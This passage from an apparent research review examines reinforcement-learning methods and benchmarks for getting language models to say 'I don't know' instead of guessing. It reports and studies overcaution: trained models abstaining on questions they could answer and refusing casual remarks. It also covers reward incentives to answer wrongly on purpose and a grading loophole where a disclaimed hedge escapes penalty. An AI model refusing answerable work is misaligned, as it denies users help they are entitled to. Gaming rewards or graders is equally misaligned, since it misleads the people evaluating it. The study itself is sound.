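Most of these experiments depend on an answer key. Reinforced Hesitation, TruthRL, RLCR and the probe all require a way to check whether an answer is right, and Abstain-R1 requires data on which questions are answerable and what each unanswerable one lacks. A poor key or checker can ruin the training. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple set of rules, the trained model abstained on 96% of questions and got almost none right.

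RLKF uses the machinery of RLHF, but a program makes its comparisons. Ordinary RLHF, which Xu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues ran for comparison, had little consistent effect on wrong answers. In the latter's tests, its effect ranged from a five-point rise, for Llama answering from memory, to a fall of about the same size when Llama could read web pages. For Qwen2.5-7B, it changed wrong answers by about one point in either setting. (The paper does not describe the preference data behind those runs, so they may not represent the best that RLHF can do.)

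None of these experiments asked people to choose between "I don't know" and a wrong answer. People could make that choice without knowing what the model knows, but they would have to recognise that the answer was wrong. For short factual questions, a developer with reliable sources to give raters could often use those sources to build an answer key and reward the model directly instead. Human judgement is needed more for long, open-ended responses.

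The experiments provide little evidence about long responses. Nearly all of them use questions with one checkable answer, such as a name, a number or a letter, so the model either answers or abstains. A long report may contain a hundred claims, of which the model should perhaps withhold three, and a single reward for the whole report wouldn't show which three. Most of the models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models know more and may be better at judging what they know, so the size of the improvement and the best penalty will probably both differ for them.

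## How abstention training fails, and the repairs tried

Several models in the experiments above ended up abstaining on nearly everything. Never answering may score best for a model that is seldom right and can't tell when it is. But training has gone wrong if the model still knows many of the answers and would score higher by giving them. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Xujun Che and colleagues show how training can lead a model to abstain on such questions even when the best policy under the reward is to keep answering them.

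### How a model comes to abstain on everything

TruthRL and many similar methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the attempt's probability. The table shows groups of eight attempts with an error penalty of L = 3.

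| Eight attempts | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 5 wrong, 1 abstention | −1.63 | +1.46 | −0.76 | +0.90 |
| 1 correct, 7 abstentions | +0.13 | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions | −0.38 | – | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 8 abstentions | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The first group favours abstention, as in the earlier TruthRL example. Once seven of the eight attempts abstain, the one remaining answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong. The size of the penalty, L, makes no difference because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A developer might set L = 9 so that the model answers only when it is more than 90% confident, but at this stage the model learns as if the threshold were 50%. When all eight attempts abstain, every reward equals the average,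 so the model learns nothing from the question.

This does no harm on questions the model can't answer, but Che and colleagues explain how it can spread to questions the model can answer. Suppose L = 4.5, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the training questions and a 20% chance on the rest. It gains 0.45 points on average by answering an easy question, but loses about 1.5 points per question by answering everything. A general shift towards abstaining therefore raises the average reward. If the same parameters control abstention on all questions, that shift also stops the model from answering the easy ones.

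Their analysis predicts collapse when three conditions hold: answering every question loses points on average, the model relies on the same limited internal signal to decide whether to answer different questions, and it can choose to abstain during training. The first condition is easy to meet on hard questions, as the mostly negative net scores on AA-Omniscience show.

The KL penalty's pull weakens along with the reward signal because both contain the same factor. If the model answers with probability a, the two forces on its log odds of answering are

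push from the reward = a(1 − a) × [p − (1 − p)L]

pull from the KL penalty = a(1 − a) × β × distance from the starting log odds

For a model that initially answers 95% of the time, the KL penalty's pull back towards answering is about 0.74β when the answering rate has fallen to 50%. At 0.1%, the log odds have moved more than three times as far, but the pull is only about 0.01β. The model may therefore take an extremely long time to reach the optimum given by the earlier formula. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would keep growing as answers disappeared, but RLHF doesn't use that version. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

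Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of trivia questions on which answering everything lost points. The model's first token had to signal whether it would answer or refuse. On 500 separate questions that the model could nearly always answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

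The only change in a control run was removing the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. Dividing by the standard deviation can't explain the collapse, because the training algorithm didn't do it. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to a median of 100%, though the average was only 65%.

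Che and colleagues built the training mixture to meet their first condition, and they haven't tested refusals in free-form text. Other evidence is mixed. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B came to abstain on every question when they trained it under the three-valued reward with small batches of 64. But the MATH model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with L = 10 abstained on only 34% of problems, although answering every problem would have lost points. That model could reason before deciding whether to answer, which may have given it better information about each problem.

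Some training systems discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones. This doesn't prevent the collapse, because the remaining groups still push the model in the same direction. Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the system withholds low-confidence answers only after deployment. The reward is the one from RLCR, with c and q as before, plus a constant and an adjustable weight α on correctness:

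αc + 1 − (q − c)²

The weight α has to be large enough that a model can't earn more by answering wrong on purpose. With α = 0, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% earns 0.79 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 1. RLCR is equivalent to α = 1, which removes this incentive but gives almost no reward for improving an answer whose chance of being right is near zero. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1 and used 2.

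With this reward, the small model's confidence cleared the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence was read from the model's internal state, so it is not yet known whether the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

### Correct answers lost to abstention

A penalty that reduces errors can also make the model withhold answers it would have got right. Gao and colleagues compared several rewards on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The first two numeric columns show the percentages correct, abstained and wrong.

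| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Net score, Llama | Net score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | −16.6 | −21.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 | +12.6 | −26.0 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | +23.4 | +6.8 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 | +26.0 | +2.1 |

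With the three-valued reward, Llama gave 32 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than with the binary reward, but also 21 fewer correct ones. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the many groups early in training that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions always earn an above-average reward in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to find more of the correct answers.

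KARL adjusts the reward according to what the model seems to know. If at least one attempt in a group is correct, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else loses 1. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use the binary reward instead, which gives no signal when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward. Using only the binary reward in the first stage doesn't work because the model completely stops abstaining, leaving no abstentions for the second stage to reward.

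KARL also lowers the threshold for answering. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and seven of them give answers. On the eighth, answering earns 2p − 1 on average. Abstaining earns 1 if all seven answers are wrong and loses 1 otherwise, an average of 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1. Answering therefore pays when

p > (1 − p)⁷

which means above about 20%, compared with 50% under the three-valued reward. The threshold rises as more of the other attempts abstain, which may be why KARL needs the first stage.

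A lower threshold should produce more correct answers and more wrong ones, and it did. Per 100 questions, Llama gave 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more wrong ones with KARL than with the three-valued reward. Qwen gave 14.4 more correct and 19.1 more wrong. KARL's net score is therefore higher for Llama and lower for Qwen, and with L = 3 it would be lower for both. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability score that gives errors less weight the more a model abstains.

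The results were more clearly favourable on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where KARL's Llama model got 58% right and 10% wrong, compared with 39% right and 4% wrong under the three-valued reward.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 50% threshold but strengthens the incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it. It computes GRPO's advantages from the three-valued reward as usual, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the group's answers that are correct. Each abstention's advantage rises by 0.67 if the group has one correct answer and five wrong ones, and falls by 0.67 if it has five correct and one wrong.

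Changing the reward itself, by giving more for abstaining on hard questions, would raise the group's average and reduce the advantage of the rare correct answers. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points. Their adjustment avoids the problem, but it can't restart a collapsed model, because p̂ is undefined when every attempt abstains.

TIAR improves only slightly on the plain three-valued reward. Pan and colleagues compared the two by F1 score, which combines the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. TIAR scored higher on 17 of the 31 test sets in AbstentionBench. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the score from 58.0 to 58.2 on questions with false premises but lowered it from 78.9 to 77.6 on mathematical word problems. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences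 of this size could be due to chance.

### Transfer to other kinds of question

Models that learn to abstain on factual questions can also abstain on other tasks, where they then give fewer correct answers. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama on Natural Questions with the three-valued reward, it abstained on 28% of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and its correct answers fell from 64% to 53%. With KARL, the model abstained on 11% of these tasks and answered 63% correctly. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it abstained on at most 3% with either method.

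Training on problems with missing information seems to harm models' mathematical ability less. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on such problems slightly improved two model families' scores on Omni-Math, a set of hard competition problems.

A habit of answering can also carry over to other tasks. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about facts that change over time, such as who was married to someone in a given year. A correct answer could earn 2 points and a correct "No Answer" only 1, and just 12.4% of the questions in the easier training set were unanswerable. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of questions about a passage, the model abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions before training and on only 11 afterwards. Its unnecessary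 abstentions also fell, from 1,047 to 4. When they raised the unanswerable share of the training data to 50%, the model abstained on everything. Both failures show how much the mix of training questions matters, even when the reward gives points for correct abstention.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on short-form and long-form questions together. A short "I don't know" earned 0.1 points, and a long answer earned its main reward only if another model found support for every claim. After training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the questions in FActScore, which asks for biographies. Because the training included long answers, we can't attribute these refusals entirely to transfer from short ones.

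The remaining answers were shorter, and the effect differed by test. On FActScore, claims per response fell from 16.6 to 8.0, but the share that were correct rose from 29% to 76%, so the average response contained about six correct claims instead of five. On LongFact, which covers a wider range of topics, the average response lost about six correct claims and two false ones.

The refusals also depended on the instructions. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues included the instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half the training prompts. When they removed it from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt.

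Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained models to abstain without an instruction to do so in the prompt. They used a single problem, about the cost of a payphone call, that omits the initial rate. Instead of using a reward, they trained Qwen3-4B to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself whose prompt included an instruction to abstain if the question was unanswerable.

After ten updates, abstention on unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science rose from 47% to 86%. Adding the instruction to the original model's prompt raised it to 75%. Correct responses to answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%. Training on the same payphone problem with the missing rate included had no such effect, so the model had learned something about missing information, not just about payphones.

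Even after training with either TIAR or the three-valued reward, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on only about 47% of questions with false premises, while Qwen3-8B abstained on nearly 90%. Pan and colleagues compare only trained models, so these figures don't show how much the training contributed. None of these transfer tests covers other languages or agentic tasks, where a model might search for an answer before abstaining.

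### Self-knowledge or incentives

Evidence suggests that models can often detect when a question is missing information, so better incentives could help them abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote anything, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average discrimination score of 0.81. Even so, the models favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

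To find the cause, they attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's attention heads and other processing blocks, and trained the gates to make the model answer and abstain correctly. Typically, about 5% of the components mattered to this choice. Those that pushed the model towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed it towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

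Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but it also raised unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 42%. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar side effect after adding an "abstention direction" to models' internal activations. Abstention rose to 88–98% on subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions, but it also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on casual remarks such as "Hey man, what's up?"

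Nguyen and colleagues had more success with a small network that uses the circuit's activity to decide whether the model should answer. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. These figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions the model answered fell only from about 30% to 25%, so most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary abstentions rather than fewer guesses.

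Li and Gu's results separate knowledge from behaviour more directly. The original Qwen3-4B's written reasoning identified the missing information in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, but the model then gave an unsupported answer in 43% of them. After the ten updates, that figure fell to 4.5%. A simple classifier trained on the original model's activations separated solvable from unsolvable problems about equally well before and after the updates, with discrimination scores of 0.957 and 0.955. The updates barely improved the model's ability to detect missing information, but the model acted on what it detected far more often.

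The objection is stronger for questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. Nguyen and colleagues exclude these questions, and Li and Gu warn that their method won't work when the model has no internal sign of doubt. Penalties helped with such questions in the earlier experiments, but the medical model trained with L = 1 often abstained on questions it could have answered correctly.

Researchers at Anthropic found one way that self-knowledge can fail on such questions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of internal features representing "can't answer" seems to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and recognising a familiar person or topic suppresses it. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it couldn't find a record of such a person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, it named a seemingly random sport. (They had to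 use strong interventions, and some gave unexpected results, so this is only part of the mechanism.)

The same features may explain an error the model made without any interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. The features for known answers were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage this error. But unless the model learned to distinguish recognising a name from having learned the fact, it could avoid the error only by also withholding correct answers about famous people.

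## What released models do when they do not know

Researchers could train and compare several versions of the mostly small models in those experiments, but outsiders can test only the finished versions of the larger models people use. AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that defines hallucination rate and net score, provides a public record of how often these larger models answer wrongly instead of abstaining. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models and has added new ones to the benchmark since November 2025.

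### How AA-Omniscience works

An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and removed or rewrote ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. The high error rates are therefore partly due to the design and don't show how often the same models are wrong in everyday use.

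The models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt instructs the model to give only the answer and says that admitting it doesn't know is better than answering incorrectly. The prompt doesn't specify the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model following this instruction strictly might abstain even when its confidence is well above the 50% threshold that net score implies, which would lower its score.

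Another model grades the replies. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. If the tested model replies that it would need to check a source to be certain, the grader records the question as not attempted.

A hedged guess normally counts as an answer, but the grader's instructions include an exception. In one example, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then names two philosophers who might have. The grade is "not attempted", although one of the two is right. A model can apparently suggest answers without risking a penalty if it first says it doesn't know.

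In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with version 1.1, which has 3,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models score lower on the new set, so scores on the two versions can't be compared directly.

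The grading model has also changed. It was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at launch and has been OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna since August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that an update replacing the graders of three benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience, moved most models by less than a point on its composite index. AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index, so its scores may have moved more. Small differences between scores from different dates are therefore unreliable, even within version 1.

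### The record since November 2025

Only three of the first 36 models had a positive net score. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported four out of 40 after Artificial Analysis added Google's new model later that month. All but one of the original 36 attempted at least 65% of the questions, and the most cautious attempted 42%.

The table shows some of the models tested since then. The company publishes accuracy, hallucination rate and net score, and any two of these determine the remaining columns. The calculated figures could be off by about a point, or by several points for some hallucination rates, because the published figures are rounded.

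| Model and date | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | +5 |
| GPT-5 (high), Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Apr 2026 | 46% | 20% | 34% | 36% | +26 |
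| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Apr 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% | +33 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | +20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Sep 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | +43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Dec 2026 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | +67 |

("High" and "xhigh" are settings for how much the model reasons before answering.)

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* put its hallucination rate at 86%, and the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues started supports that figure. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 20, so it must have answered 37% wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it did not get right (37 out of 43).

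When GPT-5.5 gave a fully right or wrong answer, it was right about 61% of the time, so the 86% is not the share of its answers that were wrong. But it hardly ever abstained when it would otherwise have been wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered nearly as many questions correctly and gave 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro, released a few months earlier, but wrong answers fell from 41% to 22%. Greater knowledge can't explain much of that drop, because it would have raised accuracy. The newer model evidently abstained far more often, though the scores don't show how Google achieved this.

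By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between these two figures means that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, which is about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

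Fable 5.2 therefore still answers wrongly more often than it abstains, even though it gives few wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is higher than that of Claude 4.1 Opus, which had a rate of 48% and got 31% of the questions in the older set wrong.

Not every wrong answer is a guess in the sense used here. A model can have good reason to be 90% confident in its answers and still get one in ten wrong. About 87% of Fable 5.2's fully right or fully wrong answers are right, so answering was probably the better choice on some of the questions it got wrong. Separating these errors from guesses would require the model's confidence in each answer, which the leaderboard does not include.

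### How some models reach very low rates

Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at about 4%. Next is LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on version 1, at 1%.

A small model can get a low hallucination rate by declining most of the questions. MiniCPM5-1B had a hallucination rate of 1%, but it was not among the top three on net score, so its net score was at most about 43. Together, these figures imply that it answered at most about 44% of the questions correctly and abstained or gave a partial answer on more than half. That last share is probably much higher, because accuracy on this benchmark rises with model size and a model with a billion parameters is very small.

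Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon almost never give a wrong answer here, so they would also have ranked among the top three on net score if they had answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. They did not rank that high, so they must have declined or only partly answered at least about a third of the questions. Fable 5.2 did so on only 9%. A user who wants as many correct answers as possible is better off with Fable 5.2.

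The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose one of the Gemini models got 60% of the questions right, a figure chosen only for illustration. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it would give wrong answers to 4% of the remaining 40%, or 1.6% of all questions. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, Fable 5.2 would score 67 points per 100 questions and the Gemini model 58. If each wrong answer lost three points instead, the Gemini model would lead by 55 to 43.

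In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the original 36 models, 26%, but it got more questions wrong than right and would have scored higher by never answering. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may still be useful with a search tool, because it can use the tool for questions it can't answer. That would depend on whether it recognised which answers were wrong, and its record on the questions it attempted isn't encouraging.

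### Errors in longer conversations

AA-Omniscience tests one fact at a time. Users often ask for explanations and then follow up, so the model makes many more claims that could be wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming.

The test has 950 opening questions, and another language model added two follow-up questions to each conversation. Except in the programming tasks, where citations are rare, the test checks the sources that models cite for their claims. An automated judge extracted individual claims, searched for the cited sources and read them in full where it could, including PDFs. A claim failed if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. To limit the cost, the judge checked up to five claims per response in a sample of 100 conversations from each of the three subjects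 other than programming.

For programming, the judge instead looked for packages, functions or arguments that didn't exist, and failed the whole response if it found one. The averages below combine the share of failed claims in three subjects with the share of failed responses in programming. They have a different denominator from AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, so they can't be compared with it.

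| Model | Average failures without web search | Average failures with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72% | – |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 54% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | – |

These numbers are much higher than those on some earlier tests of long answers. Fan and colleagues cite an error rate of around 1% for GPT-5 on LongFact without web search, taken from the system card, the technical document OpenAI published with the model. LongFact's topics are well documented online. HalluHard's questions require rarer details, and a model without web access has to recall both the details and their sources.

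A failed claim may still be true, since a model can state a fact correctly but cite the wrong source for it. The 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore not the share of its statements that were false. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

Web search removed most of the invented references but a smaller share of the unsupported details. For Opus 4.5's answers about research papers, reference failures fell from 39% to 7%, and content failures from 84% to 30%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, reference failures fell from 28% to 6%, but content failures only from 74% to 52%. The models often couldn't open the PDFs they found, according to Fan and colleagues. They could have said that they had seen only the abstract, but evidently many responses filled in the details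 anyway.

Search didn't help in every domain. GPT-5.2-thinking's failure rate on legal questions was 34% without search and 36% with it, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming with search than without.

In the three subjects with citations, failures became more common later in the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response appeared again in a later one. In programming, failures became less common as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think this is because users tend to start with a broad request and then ask about one function, which leaves the model less to invent.

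More reasoning did not reliably lower failure rates. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% with a little, 34% with a medium amount and 26% with the most. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also tended to write longer answers with more claims, so a lower failure rate doesn't always mean fewer unsupported claims in total.

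### Invented things and obscure ones

The main HalluHard test does not measure abstention, because a model that declines to answer makes no claims for the judge to check. Fan and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with 350 short questions. Half of the art and research questions were about works or papers the team had made up. The other half used the same wording but were about real, obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations.

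Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave wrong answers more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model's training data contains no consistent trace of an invented title but may contain just enough about an obscure one for the model to attempt an answer.

This fits the earlier calculation that binary rewards discourage abstention mainly where a model has a fair chance of being right. The Claude 3.5 Haiku experiments suggest another explanation, that recognising a name suppresses the model's tendency to decline. Both may be true, and testing finished models can't distinguish between them.

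A model could therefore do well on benchmarks that test abstention with invented or impossible questions and still guess about real people and papers it barely knows. Such guesses are probably the more common problem for users.

The short test also complicates the earlier finding that reasoning models abstain less. DeepSeek's models showed that pattern, but GPT-5.2-thinking abstained significantly more than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure items. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't have to make it guess more, though the two families differ in too many ways for this comparison to explain the opposite results.

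### Answers that have gone out of date

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested several leading chatbots on questions closer to those the public might ask. Its staff put the same 22 questions to the chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Human assessors judged the responses on criteria that included whether a chatbot expressed uncertainty and recognised that its information might be old.

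Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

An outdated answer differs from a guess about a stranger's birthday because the model may have learned the fact correctly and show no sign of doubt. A reward for abstaining when uncertain therefore wouldn't necessarily help. If the answer key used in training is as old as the model's knowledge, the reward will even favour the outdated answer. The model would have to learn which kinds of facts change and either check them or give the date of its information.

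Full Fact's questions are useful here mainly because they show a kind of confident error that tests of fixed facts largely miss. Repeating them daily can also reveal whether a chatbot's answer changes from one day to the next, which a user who asks once can't see. The small set of questions can't provide a general error rate, and Full Fact didn't design it to measure how often chatbots abstain.

### Why the scores don't credit a training method

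Outsiders can't tell how much RLHF, RLVR, model size or a system prompt contributes to abstention, because the laboratories don't publish enough about how they train these models. Unlike the Tülu and OLMo developers, they rarely release versions from before and after each training stage.

Outside analysts have mostly pointed to knowledge to explain the results. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5.4, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed most of the gain to knowledge, with only a modest improvement in hallucination. When Grok 4 led on accuracy in 2025, Jackson and colleagues suggested its size might be the reason, since Elon Musk had said it had three trillion parameters. Both explanations are inferred from scores and public remarks, and neither involves a reward for abstaining.

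Size alone is unlikely to explain abstention. Among models with published parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had a hallucination rate of 51% and a better net score than versions of the larger Chinese model Kimi K2.

Some leaderboard scores may also combine answers from more than one model. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2 with the label "Default Fallback", and it listed the earlier Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback". The labels suggest that another model answers when the main one doesn't.

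The AA-Omniscience prompt tells every model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but most users don't. Such instructions made a large difference in the experiments by Moon and by Wang and colleagues, so Gemini 4's rate of 4% might be much higher in an ordinary conversation. Running the same questions with and without that sentence would show how much of the models' caution depends on it.

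## How benchmarks and leaderboards score "I don't know"

Few benchmarks give developers a reason to build that caution into a model. Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks score abstentions and found that nine give them no credit. By Observation 1, guessing is therefore the better strategy on those nine.

### Ten benchmarks from four leaderboards

Developers and the press follow only a few of the many benchmarks, so Kalai and colleagues chose benchmarks from four popular leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. Two of these, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. HELM Capabilities uses five and the Open LLM Leaderboard six, with three in common. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), are single tests with their own leaderboards, which brings the total to ten different tests.

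| Benchmark | What it tests | How it scores a response |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science | multiple choice |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | multiple choice |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | automatic checks |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad mathematics | match with a reference answer* |
| WildBench | requests from real users | rating from 1 to 10* |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | multiple choice or exact match |
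| MATH (level 5) | hard competition mathematics | match with a reference answer* |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | multiple choice |
| SWE-bench | fixing faults in real software | tests that the new code must pass |
| HLE | expert questions in dozens of fields | multiple choice or match with a reference answer* |

(An asterisk means that a language model does the grading.)

Only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know". The four benchmarks with asterisks use language models to grade answers, and these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, so a bluff may also score higher than it should.

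Whether a test rewards "I don't know" matters more for some of these tests than for others. One IFEval task is to summarise a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words without using commas. A model has no reason to answer "I don't know" to that, so it hardly matters that IFEval wouldn't reward it.

HELM also includes hundreds of tests that its main leaderboard leaves out, and some of them reward admitting ignorance. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The audit therefore describes the scores that get the most attention, not every kind of scoring available.

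### WildBench may prefer a flawed answer

WildBench gives some credit for abstaining, but it may be very little, possibly less than it gives an answer with hallucinations. Its grading instructions assign a 3 or 4 to poor responses that don't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to fair responses with some issues, including factual errors and hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues expect "I don't know" to score 3 or 4 on WildBench because it doesn't solve the user's problem. A fluent answer containing an invented fact could score 5 or 6. If so, WildBench discourages abstention more than binary grading does, because even an answer certain to be wrong could score about two points more than an abstention.

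This is an inference from the wording of the instructions. Kalai and colleagues did not submit abstentions to WildBench's graders, which might score a well-explained "I don't know" higher than the instructions suggest.

### Why HLE's calibration error doesn't measure hallucination

HLE asks models to state their confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%, and reports calibration error as well as accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues examined it, most models had calibration errors above 70%. HLE's creators suggest that calibration error gives some indication of hallucination, but two extreme cases show that it doesn't always reflect how much a model hallucinates.

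Calibration error does not measure how often a model invents answers. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero, while a model that answers every question correctly with the same stated confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications it would be better to withhold low-confidence answers, because some users ignore the warnings. This concern applies to the first model even though its errors wouldn't count as hallucinations under the narrower definition, which covers only confident errors, and even though it arguably deceives nobody, since it attaches a warning to every answer.

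Artificial Analysis publishes its grading prompt, which it took unchanged from HLE. Under this prompt, the grading model must record 100% confidence if a response contains no confidence score. A model that replied only "I don't know" would therefore be recorded as wrong and completely confident, the worst possible result for calibration.

### The Intelligence Index at the end of 2026

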